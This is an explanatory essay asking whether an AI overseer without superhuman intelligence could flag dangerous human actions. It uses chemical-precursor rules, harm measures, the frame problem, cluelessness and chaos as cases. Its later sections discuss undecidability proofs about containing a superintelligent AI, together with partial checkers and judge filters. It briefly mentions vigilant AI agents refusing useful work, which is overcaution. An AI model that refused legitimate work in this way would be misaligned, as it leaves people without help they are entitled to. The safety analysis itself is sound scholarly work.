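# Could an AI without superhuman intelligence recognise dangerous human actions in advance?

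## What would it mean for an AI to recognise a dangerous action in advance?

Recognising a dangerous action in advance means telling, before any harm occurs, that what a person is doing or planning is likely to cause harm. Shopkeepers, bank staff, air traffic controllers and police officers all do some of this work, and software helps with parts of it. Writers on AI safety disagree about how intelligent an AI would have to be to take it over. Some hold that only an AI far beyond human ability could do it reliably, while others think much simpler systems would be enough for many kinds of harm.

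A useful test case is a person buying a large amount of a regulated chemical. The European Commission (2018) describes explosives precursors as substances with legitimate uses that people can also misuse to make explosives. It counts the attacks in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017 among those in which terrorists used homemade explosives. Should anyone step in when a customer asks for far more of such a chemical than a household could use and offers cash?

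One way to recognise a dangerous action is to predict its probable consequences. A forecasting overseer would estimate the chance of an explosion with and without the sale, and would object if the sale raised that chance too much. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar component for checking an AI's own answers. Designers name one harmful event, a predictor estimates how likely that event is if the answer goes out and if it does not, and the system withholds the answer if giving it would raise the probability by a set amount. Doing the same for the chemical would require a world model, which is an internal model that predicts the consequences of an action. It would have to cover what this buyer wants, what the buyer can build, and who might intervene.

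A shop can also apply a rule instead of forecasting what a buyer will do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) bars sellers from supplying certain explosives precursors above a fixed concentration, in any quantity, to members of the general public, except to licence holders in countries that issue licences. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), which concern the precursors of illegal drugs, set quantity thresholds for each substance. In both cases the clerk checks a label or a scale without judging the buyer's plans. This is rule-based oversight, which means blocking or flagging actions that meet a stated condition, without forecasting their consequences. The European Union considered the consequences earlier, when it drafted its concentration limits, by asking whether a weaker product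 would still serve its lawful purposes while being much less likely to end up in a bomb.

Or the clerk can compare this buyer with past buyers. The same law requires shops to report suspicious transactions, and its warning signs include a customer who cannot plausibly explain the intended use, who insists on paying in large amounts of cash, or who wants quantities "uncommon for legitimate use". Judging whether a quantity is uncommon requires knowing what ordinary sales look like. A classifier, a model trained to sort inputs into categories such as allowed and not allowed, can draw on many more sales than the clerk can. It learns from past purchases that people have labelled and scores a new one by its resemblance to them, without needing to represent what an explosive does.

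The full-foresight claim is that an overseer must model all the consequences of all the actions a person can take, so an AI would need superhuman intelligence to reliably stop people from doing dangerous things. The opposing view is that rules, narrow detectors or cautious estimates are enough for limited kinds of harm. An overseer that used these methods could be useful even if it knew nothing about most of the possible consequences of the actions it watches.

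Perhaps no mind, however powerful, could foresee everything. If so, no overseer could have complete foresight, but one might still be useful without it.

### Actions, harms and precursors

An action here is whatever unit the overseer judges, which could be one purchase, one message, one command to a computer, or a whole plan. The choice of unit matters because ten ordinary purchases can add up to an extraordinary one. Bengio and colleagues similarly need a separate assumption about the whole sequence of answers, because answers that each pass their check could still combine into a larger risk. The European law addresses the problem more simply for licensed buyers, by having the seller write the amount of each sale on the licence.

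A dangerous action is one that substantially raises the probability of serious harm compared with not taking it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows why this comparison matters with a medical example in which a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment B cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive (with A, half of the uncured 40% recover anyway), so both cut the risk of death from 50% to 20%, and neither is dangerous by this definition. Yet A kills nobody, while half of the 20% killed by B, or one patient in ten, would have recovered without treatment.

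To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues measure harm as the shortfall against what would have happened under some default action, and ignore the cases in which the patient came out ahead:

expected harm = E[ max(0, U(default) − U(action)) ]

Here U is the value of the outcome to the person affected and E is the average over all the ways things might go. With survival worth 1 and death worth 0, the expected harm is 0 for A and 0.1 for B. This measure is finer than a comparison of probabilities, but harder to apply. A trial can show that 50% die without treatment and 20% with it, but not which of the dead would otherwise have lived, so the calculation needs a causal model of how the treatment works. For the chemical sale, the extra work makes little difference. If almost nobody dies in an explosion when the sale does not happen, then the sale helped to cause nearly all the deaths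 that follow it, and the two measures give nearly the same number.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also defines harm relative to a default value, and treats choosing that value as a complicated matter to settle case by case. "Not taking the action" is a sensible default at a shop counter, where a refusal causes a lawful buyer some inconvenience, but a poor one for a hospital pharmacist, whose refusal may kill a patient. Bengio and colleagues therefore limit their analysis to settings where not acting is the cautious option.

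Their threshold for "substantially" applies to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful event. On that scale, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as large as a rise from 10% to 18%, although the second adds about 80 times as much risk. A designer who wanted to limit the absolute number of disasters would set a different threshold.

A harm class is a kind of harm specified in advance, such as aircraft collisions or attacks with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe a scheme in which designers name an event that serves as the harm class, such as severe mental-health harm to a given number of a chatbot's users. They regard choosing the right event as a very difficult question of values and do not try to settle it. Naming a harm class greatly narrows the task, but a detector for bomb-making would not help against fraud or poisoning.

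A precursor is an observable step, material or tool that a given harm usually requires. The term comes from chemistry, but it can also cover a reconnaissance visit or a stolen password. Most precursors have innocent uses, so seeing one is evidence of danger but seldom proof. Lists of precursors also become outdated. The European Union notes that criminals can quickly change which substances they use, so it allows additions to its list of reportable chemicals without a new law.

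An overseer is a system that watches actions or plans and can flag, delay or block them before harm occurs. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) is named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The paper distinguishes a "safe" agent, which keeps its own actions within set limits, from a "vigilant" agent, which prevents a human from harming herself. Its example of primitive vigilance is the message that asks whether the user really wants to delete all her files. An overseer is vigilant in this sense, but it also tries to prevent harm to other people. Weld and Etzioni expected users to find vigilance extremely annoying, and they worried that a vigilant agent might turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

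Some overseers monitor machines. A guardrail is a component that checks a proposed action or answer and can withhold it. Scalable oversight means methods that let a less capable judge supervise a more capable system's work.

### Scale and judgement

Superhuman intelligence means better judgement than the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. An AI can be faster than humans, have wider reach or be more skilled at one task without meeting that definition, but people often confuse these advantages with superhuman intelligence when they argue about oversight.

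Software can read far more messages than any person could, though it may judge each one less accurately than a trained reader would. At ten seconds a message, a person working ordinary office hours would need about 1,500 years to read a billion messages. Suppose a trained reader recognises 90% of the threatening messages she sees but has time for only one message in a thousand, chosen at random. She finds about 0.09% of all the threats. Software that reads every message and recognises half of the threats finds more than 500 times as many. Reading more messages also produces more mistakes. If the software wrongly flags one harmless message in a hundred, a billion messages yield about ten million false alarms, which somebody with better judgement has to sort.

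A report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, also criticises standard definitions of superintelligence for conflating learning with competence. The distinction matters for overseers because a detector can be very competent at spotting last year's bomb-making chemicals and still have no way to learn to spot this year's.

As of late 2026, AI systems surpass experts at some tasks, including parts of mathematics, and fall short of them at others. Whether an overseer has superhuman intelligence therefore depends on the task.

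### Measuring reliability

An overseer can be reliable in some senses but not others. Suppose people take 1,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous, and the overseer flags 30 of the 1,000.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 968 | 970 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of dangerous actions that the overseer flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, here 22 of 990, or about 2.2%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are dangerous, here 8 of 30, or about 27%. The base rate is the share of all watched actions that are dangerous, here 1%. At a lower base rate, the same overseer would have lower precision.

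All of these figures describe the same overseer on the same day. Both the 80% of dangerous actions it catches and the 27% of its flags that are correct are accurate figures, but the overseer looks much better when judged by the first. Overall accuracy is the least useful measure. This overseer classifies 976 of the 1,000 actions correctly, while a device that never flags anything classifies 990 correctly and misses every dangerous one.

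Whether 27% precision is good enough depends on what a flag leads to. European sellers must report suspicious transactions but may choose whether to refuse them. If a flag leads only to a report, the 22 harmless buyers may never notice. If it leads to a refusal, they can't buy their goods, and if it leads to an arrest, 27% precision looks intolerable.

Such a table is hard to fill in because a dangerous action raises the probability of harm but may not lead to any. If a certain kind of purchase leads to an attack one time in five, anyone who counted only outcomes would score four of every five flags on such purchases as false alarms. Successful prevention adds to the problem, since a blocked plan causes no harm that would confirm the flag was right. Evaluators therefore need an independent way to label actions as dangerous, such as expert review or staged attempts, and the error rates they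 measure can be no more reliable than those labels.

The counts also leave out warning time, the interval between the flag and the last moment at which someone could still prevent the harm. A prompt before a file deletion gives the user only until the next click. Flagging the sale of an explosives precursor can give far more time, since the European Union observes that criminals may make and use explosives a significant time after buying the ingredients. It requires sellers to keep records of restricted sales for 18 months and to report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of considering it suspicious. Early warnings usually rest on less evidence, though. A clerk sees only a customer and what they are buying, while police who find the finished device know much more but may have only hours left to act.

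## Why might an overseer have to foresee every consequence?

The case for the full-foresight claim starts from the fact that the same action can be harmless in one setting and deadly in another. A person who buys fertiliser, lends a neighbour a van or books a flight has usually done nothing dangerous, yet each of these could help someone carry out an attack. The argument runs as follows:

1. An action is dangerous because of what it leads to.
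2. What it leads to depends on the circumstances and on what other people do later.
3. Almost any ordinary action can be a step towards serious harm.
4. So an overseer cannot clear an action as safe without following its consequences.
5. No mind of human ability can follow all the consequences of all the actions open to people.
6. So an overseer that reliably stops dangerous actions needs superhuman intelligence.

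A simple count illustrates the fifth premise. Suppose a person has 20 options at each of 10 steps. That gives 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of actions. An overseer that checked a million sequences a second would need about four months to check them all. With 20 steps there are about 10²⁶ sequences, and an overseer a million times faster would still need more than three million years. Making the overseer 20 times faster would let it check only one more step in the same time. The count also leaves out the actions of everyone who might respond to this person.

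An overseer may not have to examine every possible sequence of actions separately, even if there are a huge number of them. Navigation software can find the shortest route across a city without listing the trillions of possible routes, because many routes share the same stretches of road and the software works out the best way to each junction only once. Different sequences of human actions often lead to the same result too. For example, a chemical ends up in the same garage whether its buyer pays before or after lunch. The harder problem is knowing which differences between sequences matter.

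### Harm through inaction

The demand for unlimited foresight is older than any working AI. SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* traces Asimov's First Law to a May 1941 story and the full set of three laws to a March 1942 story. The First Law's ban on injuring people requires a robot to consider only the effects of its own actions. Its clause about harm "through inaction", which covers an overseer's whole job, makes the robot responsible for dangers it had no part in, including those that people create for themselves and each other.

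Sean Carroll, in *Asimov's First Law*, objects that people are constantly coming to harm all over the world. A robot that took the law's inaction clause literally would immediately try to stop all of it, even if Carroll only wanted the robot to vacuum the floor. He attributes this to computers following instructions literally, without the implied limit "within reason". Today's language models often infer such unstated limits, but somebody still has to decide how much harm, and to whom, an overseer can reasonably be expected to prevent.

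Dropping the inaction clause causes trouble too, as Asimov saw. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) describes a story in which robots keep "rescuing" workers whose job briefly exposes them to fairly harmless gamma radiation, so officials obtain robots that may not injure people but need not protect them. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then choose not to. Letting go would not break the rule, because the robot could still prevent the harm, and afterwards it would have no duty to act.

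Clarke also points out that in many of Asimov's stories, every action open to a robot carries some risk to a human. In one, a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. A useful robot therefore has to judge how much risk to accept, and it may lose the chance to help while it deliberates, a failure Clarke calls "paralysis by analysis". In 1985 Asimov added a "Zeroth Law" that protects humanity as a whole. Clarke thinks this makes the robot's judgement even harder, because probabilities are far harder to estimate for large groups than for individuals.

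Asimov's clause is demanding because it sets no limit on the kind of harm, its place or its probability. A lifeguard also has a duty not to let people come to harm through inaction, but it covers only drowning, on one beach, during working hours, so it does not require superhuman intelligence.

### The frame problem

Even a single action in a single room has more consequences than anyone could list. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates this with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but it has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along with the battery.

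The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, then starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The bomb explodes before it finishes. Their next robot, R2D1, sorts implications by relevance so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room adding thousands of items to its list of things to ignore until the bomb goes off.

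Dennett's robots suffer from the frame problem. The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term for a narrower difficulty. Programmers who described the world to a computer in formal logic had to state what each action leaves unchanged. Moving a blue block leaves it blue, and so does picking it up, but the computer needs a separate statement for each. With 100 kinds of action and 100 properties, that could mean 10,000 statements. A general rule that blue things stay blue would be false, since someone might paint them. Some researchers had their programs assume that an action changes only what its description mentions. That repeats R1's mistake, because the description of pulling a wagon does not mention the bomb.

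Dennett uses the term for the broader problem of how any thinker finds the few facts that matter in time to use them. He argues that perfect forecasts would not solve it. Suppose R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect of its action, including 0.7864 that the wheels would make an audible noise and 0.997 that the bomb would stay on the wagon. It would still have to pick out the fact about the bomb before the explosion. Dennett concludes that a planner needs to be a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows". An overseer that modelled every consequence of a chemical sale would likewise still have to pick out the ones that matter in time to act.

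People cope with the frame problem every day using ordinary intelligence, though they make mistakes. Dennett's example is making a midnight snack, which depends on many banal facts that nobody consciously reviews. He suggests that if people seldom paint themselves into corners, it may be less because they plan well than because they remember stories about fools who did and check their progress as they go. An overseer could likewise learn from past disasters and recheck a plan at each stage.

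An overseer that ignores most consequences will sometimes ignore the one that kills somebody. Dennett warns that systems built around stock situations perform well when events fit those situations but recover badly when they don't. This is a good reason to expect the overseer to miss some dangers, but it gives little support to the idea that listing more consequences would prevent those misses.

### Cluelessness about the distant future

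Moral philosophers have reached a similar problem by thinking about the long-term effects of actions. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (James Lenman, 2000) argues against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends entirely on its consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009), his argument is that many actions affect which people come to exist, and the effects of those people's lives spread enormously and in ways nobody can trace. The foreseeable consequences are therefore a tiny fraction of the total. If the right action is the one with the best actual consequences, then nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Lenman rejected consequentialism because he considered this implication absurd. Someone who believes an overseer must foresee every consequence could use the first half of his argument, since an overseer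 that sees only the foreseeable consequences misses almost all of them.

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) shows how a small act can start such a chain. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people's journeys by a few seconds, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. The delay almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, who will do different things for a lifetime.

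Some philosophers had hoped that such effects fade like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that they grow, because each new person affects the existence of others. Another hope was that the good and bad effects cancel out. They do so only in part. If an action has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, then their sum Sₙ has an average size of about

E|Sₙ| ≈ 0.8 × √n

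For 10,000 effects, that is about 80 units in either direction, far more than a foreseeable benefit of one unit. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one action will turn out better overall than another.

She does not think this should stop anyone from helping the old lady. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past, and any such story about one choice has an equally plausible counterpart about the other. These possibilities cancel out in the action's expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability, though the actual consequences will not cancel out.

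This reply also bears on the first premise of the full-foresight claim, that an action is dangerous because of what it leads to. If an action is dangerous because it makes harm more likely, then helping the old lady is not dangerous. It may lead to a dictator, but nobody has any reason to think it makes one more likely. An overseer can therefore approve it without tracing its effects.

Lenman objected to reasoning of this kind because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can give contradictory results. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves answers that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle,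 and that the paired stories about the old lady are a clear case where it works. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) defends the principle differently, arguing that nobody can justify it independently but that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality.

Greaves does see a difficulty in what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are serious reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which affects the size of the population, and people reasonably disagree about whether that is good or bad overall. In such cases we cannot assume that the possible good and bad effects cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than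 she believes.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, offers a way to separate the effects worth studying from the rest. Some causes work only if countless other details happen to be right, as when helping the old lady leads two strangers to meet and have a child. Friederich calls this sensitive causation and argues that people can disregard it when deciding what to do. Other causes, like flicking a light switch, work under a wide range of conditions. Because their effects recur, people can investigate them. For example, GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, examined whether bednets increased insecticide resistance, distorted local markets, led to unequal treatment or drew skilled workers away from more urgent jobs, and concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits.

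An overseer can use the same distinction. The route from an explosives precursor to a bomb works in many towns and for many buyers who want one, so an overseer can learn from past attacks when judging future sales, but the route from a bus ticket to a war depends on a string of coincidences, and an overseer loses nothing by ignoring it. Some cases remain hard. Friederich mentions research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to prepare for pandemics, which could also cause an outbreak or help somebody make a weapon. An overseer would have reasons both to allow such work and to forbid it, and might not learn how to weigh them just by knowing more about the causes.

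Other philosophers defend making decisions without considering most consequences. In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Burch-Brown argues on statistical grounds that people can know that certain patterns of action tend to have better results, even when they don't know most consequences of a particular act. In *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020), Thorstad and Mogensen argue that it is often rational to decide using rules of thumb that simplify or ignore long-term effects.

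DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, replies that people need some reason to think a rule of thumb tracks an action's total consequences, and that nobody has such a reason when the consequences extend across the whole cosmos. That is a strong objection to anyone who claims to be improving the universe as a whole, but an overseer can aim for much less. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgement where they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. Air traffic controllers meet both conditions, though someone trying to prevent the misuse of a technology invented last month may not meet either.

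Slater (*The Journal of Ethics*, 2026) considers "closed scenarios", cases set up so that consequences cannot spread. No real overseer works in one, but an overseer responsible only for a specified harm over a fixed period has a similar advantage, because it can stop following consequences at a definite point.

Without such a stopping point, an overseer would run into trouble however intelligent it was. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that if everyday actions have major unforeseeable effects, then standard moral constraints on doing harm imply, absurdly, that people should try to do as little as possible. Doing little would not solve the overseer's problem, because blocking an action also has consequences. Stopping the man who wants to help the old lady, for example, changes who meets whom and who is alive in 30 years. If the overseer must trace every effect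 before approving his action, it must do the same before blocking it.

### Chaos and the forecasting horizon

Suppose an overseer did need to see much further ahead than people can. Would superhuman intelligence be enough? Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that chaos limits every predictor, however intelligent. In a chaotic system small uncertainties grow exponentially, so that

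error after t days = initial error × 2^(t/d)

where d is the number of days it takes the error to double. If d is two days, then measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately buys about 20 more days of useful prediction. Another thousandfold improvement buys only another 20. No one can measure anything with perfect precision, and Heninger and Johnson add that quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which chaos can amplify until it affects large objects.

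Weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson put the useful limit of detailed weather simulations at about 10 days, after which historical averages do better. But Washenko (2026) reports in *Google open-sources an AI model it says can help with earlier hurricane warnings* that Google's WeatherNext model can forecast a storm's track and intensity up to 15 days ahead. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model can give an extra day of warning, making a three-day forecast about as good as an earlier model's two-day forecast.

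DeepMind's model predicted the path of Hurricane Isaias, which struck near Destin, Florida, in October 2026, more accurately than conventional models did. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first sent the storm towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) found that by early September, the model's track forecasts had also beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific that year.

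These gains are large, but there is still a limit to how far ahead the model can predict. The gains also did not require superhuman intelligence, since the model predicts storms better than expert forecasters but cannot assess anything else.

Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons can behave chaotically, but they consider it unsettled whether whole brains do. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable. If so, no intelligence could be certain what the buyer of a chemical will do with it next year. It might still know how often such buyers turn out to be dangerous, because the statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when its details are not. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics also shift unpredictably. If human behaviour is like this, a detector trained on last year's buyers could fail without warning.

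Readers of the post raised two good objections. One was that people deal with weather partly by preparing for whatever comes, and that a skilled pinball player keeps the ball where its motion is easier to control. An overseer could similarly lock up a chemical instead of predicting what each customer will do with it. The other was that a mind can fall far short of omniscience and still be far better than any human. This is a fair defence of superhuman overseers, which might well catch dangers that people miss, but it does not support the claim that an overseer must foresee everything. Chaos is also only one obstacle to foreseeing everything, since computability theory sets separate limits on predicting what programs will do.

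### Clearing every action or catching most dangerous ones

If reliable oversight requires foreseeing every consequence, even a superintelligence cannot provide it. If it requires less foresight than that, defenders of the full-foresight claim have to show that humans still cannot foresee enough, and they cannot show this by counting 10 trillion sequences.

The weakest premise is the fourth, that an overseer cannot clear an action without following its consequences. This is true if clearing an action means being certain that it will never contribute to serious harm. But an overseer that catches most dangerous actions of a given kind can be useful without that certainty.

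An overseer can recognise a dangerous action without foreseeing every consequence. Suppose a person chooses from 20 options at each of 10 steps, and a certain attack always requires one particular purchase, which is an option at every step. About 4 trillion of the 10 trillion possible sequences include that purchase. An overseer that checks each of the person's actions for it will notice every route to the attack after at most 10 checks, without following any sequence to its end. Most of those 4 trillion sequences are harmless, so the overseer will raise many false alarms. It will also miss an attacker who finds a substitute for the purchase. A more intelligent overseer could reduce both kinds of error.

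The value of stopping most attempts, but not all, depends on the harm. An overseer that catches each attempt with 99% probability has only about a 37% chance of catching all of 100 independent attempts. That record would be excellent for shoplifting but terrible for engineered pandemics. Harms that nobody has thought of are even harder to catch, because nobody can list their precursors. For harms like pandemics and those nobody has imagined, there is a strong argument for an overseer with much better foresight than a shop clerk's, though even that overseer would have to work without seeing everything.

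## Does computability theory rule out a reliable detector of harm?

Chaos limits prediction because nobody can measure the world precisely enough. Computability theory, the study of which problems a computer can solve at all, sets a limit that would remain even with perfect measurements. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses this theory to argue that no procedure can always tell whether a machine will harm people. The proof is short and correct, but it rules out much less than the title suggests.

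### The halting problem

The proof builds on a result that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church reached independently in the 1930s. The halting problem is to work out, given a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem by trying one set of whole numbers after another, and stop if it found one. For more than three centuries, nobody could have said whether this search would end. Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s showed that it would not.

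Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem for every program. If a program H always gave the right answer, a programmer could use it to write another program, C. Given the text of any program, C uses H to check whether that program would halt when fed its own text. If H outputs "halts", C loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", C stops. When C is fed its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so no such H can exist.

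Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare this to a library catalogue that states whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalogue fails when an author reads the entry for her own book and does the opposite.

### A program that harms people only if it finishes

Alfonseca and colleagues define the harming problem as deciding, for any program and any input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. They assume that somebody has already defined harm precisely. Then they describe a program called HaltHarm, which has two steps:

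1. Run program T on input I.
2. Harm humans.

T can be any program. It runs in isolation from the outside world, so the first step harms nobody. HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T finishes, so it harms humans exactly when T halts on I.

Suppose a perfect harm detector exists. To find out whether a program T halts, anyone could write the matching HaltHarm and submit it to the detector without running it. The detector would classify HaltHarm as harmful exactly when T halts, which would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no perfect harm detector exists.

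Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program a computer can run, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no procedure could block such a machine in every case where it would do harm and let it act in all other cases.

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no single procedure can always finish and correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether it will cause harm. Each detector must fail on some program, but different detectors can fail on different ones, and any particular program may be easy to judge. The paper's example of a hard problem is finding "busy beavers", very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible for their size before stopping. The paper reported that the best one known with five internal states ran for 47,176,870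 steps, and that about 40 others of that size remained unresolved. Volunteers settled all of these in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, although no general method for finding busy beavers can exist.

The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), adds the important qualification that approximate solutions remain possible, with an error rate that is at best "arbitrarily small, yet positive". The theorem therefore does not rule out an overseer with a tiny error rate, which would be a major achievement.

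Both versions also claim that strict containment requires simulating the machine. Like the full-foresight claim, this goes beyond what the proof establishes. If a program contains no instruction that affects anything outside the computer, a checker can clear it by reading its code, without simulating it.

### Rice's theorem

The same limit applies to many properties besides harm. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of a program's input-output behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, nobody can write a checker that determines for every program whether it ever outputs the letter X, or whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, which anyone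 can measure.

Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could write a general test for whether a machine is intelligent, and they say the theorem also covers whether a machine harms humans. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that these traits can depend on how a machine works as well as on what it outputs. A machine might write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give the same output as a machine that never handled the secret. Someone watching the memory could steal the secret only from the first machine, so the two differ in how well they contain it. Intelligence may also depend on speed, since a version of ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent. Rice's theorem alone cannot show that properties that depend on how a machine works are undecidable.

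The objection is sound, but it does not show that a perfect harm detector is possible. The HaltHarm proof does not use Rice's theorem, and Fox accepts that containment is undecidable if it means only that a machine's outputs never harm humans. Fox also proves that some properties that Rice's theorem does not cover are undecidable, and suspects that containment is one of them.

### From programs to people

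An overseer of human actions has to judge people rather than programs. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's 1948 remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who follows instructions strictly "is in effect a universal machine", meaning one that can run any program. They use the remark to support their point about superintelligent machines, but it also suggests a human version of the proof. A man could vow to work through a computation by hand and to plant a bomb if it ever finishes. A detector that could tell, for every such man and every computation, whether he will ever plant the bomb would solve the halting problem.

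The proof, however, requires the man to have unlimited paper and an unlimited lifespan. At one step a second, without sleep, he would complete about 2.5 billion steps in 80 years. An ordinary computer can do that many in seconds, so an overseer could run the computation and see whether he would live to finish it. The overseer wouldn't need to run it, though, because preparing a bomb to go with such a vow is already a dangerous action, whether or not the computation ever ends.

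Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies the halting problem to decision-makers in general, including a dog deciding whether to fight or flee. The argument assumes only that a computer could in principle simulate the decision process. If failing to answer by a deadline counts as "no", every decision is predictable in principle, because a simulation can run until the deadline and stop. But Lloyd shows that any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decision. If some method were always fast enough, a decider could apply it to itself before the deadline and then do the opposite of the prediction. The delay need not be enormous. Lloyd cites a result that this contrary case takes at most a time proportional to the square of the deadline, so a million steps might become something like a trillion.

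These proofs rely on something that can obtain a prediction and act against it, which people can also do. If a bank announces that it flags transfers above $10,000, a fraudster can send $9,900. However intelligent an overseer is, it cannot announce correct predictions to a person who is able and determined to prove them wrong. It can avoid part of this problem by keeping its verdicts secret until it acts. Once it has blocked an action, the person can no longer falsify the prediction by choosing differently.

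### Checkers that err on the side of blocking

A detector can be safe without always being right. A one-sided checker approves only the programs it can show to be harmless and blocks the rest, including those it cannot decide about. The theorem does not rule out such a checker, because the checker's only mistakes are blocking harmless programs.

Suppose engineers submit 1,000 control programs to a chemical plant, and 10 of them would eventually open a valve and release toxic gas. The programs could do harm only by opening this valve. A simple checker approves the 890 programs that contain no command to open it and blocks the other 110, of which 100 are harmless. Some of those 100 might, for instance, open the valve only when the tank is empty. A better checker also spends up to an hour on each blocked program, looking for a proof that the program never releases gas. Suppose it finds proofs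 for 60.

| | Harmful programs blocked | Harmless programs blocked | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple checker | 10 of 10 | 100 of 990 | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| With proof search | 10 of 10 | 40 of 990 | 4.0% | 20% |

More time or a cleverer search would clear more of the remaining 40, but any checker of this kind must wrongly block infinitely many harmless programs. If it wrongly blocked only a finite number, adding those to a list of exceptions would produce the perfect detector that the theorem rules out. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) derives a similar trade-off from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the limits of formal proof. A verifier that works within a formal system rich enough to describe a general-purpose AI must either miss some genuine guarantees of safety or issue false ones.

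A one-sided checker is suitable only when blocking a program is the cautious option. If one of the 40 programs ran the plant's cooling system, a designer might do better with a guardrail that lets a program run despite a small estimated probability of harm.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that partial safety is not enough against risks to humanity's existence. This is a serious objection to a detector that misses one harmful program in a million, because a single miss could be fatal. It is a weaker objection to a one-sided checker, which misses none as long as its account of harm and of the world is correct. But a superintelligence that could take only provably harmless actions might be able to do very little.

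### Programs that always stop

Designers can also avoid undecidable cases by choosing which programs to allow. Yampolskiy accepts that engineers can fully verify a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. Melo and colleagues similarly propose restricting AI to systems that always halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of calculation on each input, so it always halts. If the input is L bits long, a verifier could in principle check the output for all 2ᴸ possible inputs. But even for 100-bit inputs, about a dozen characters of text, this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion checks a second.

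Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter in which a judge program checks each output as the network produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns an approved substitute. The system never returns a rejected output, whatever the network does, but running the judge takes extra time and the substitutes may be less accurate.

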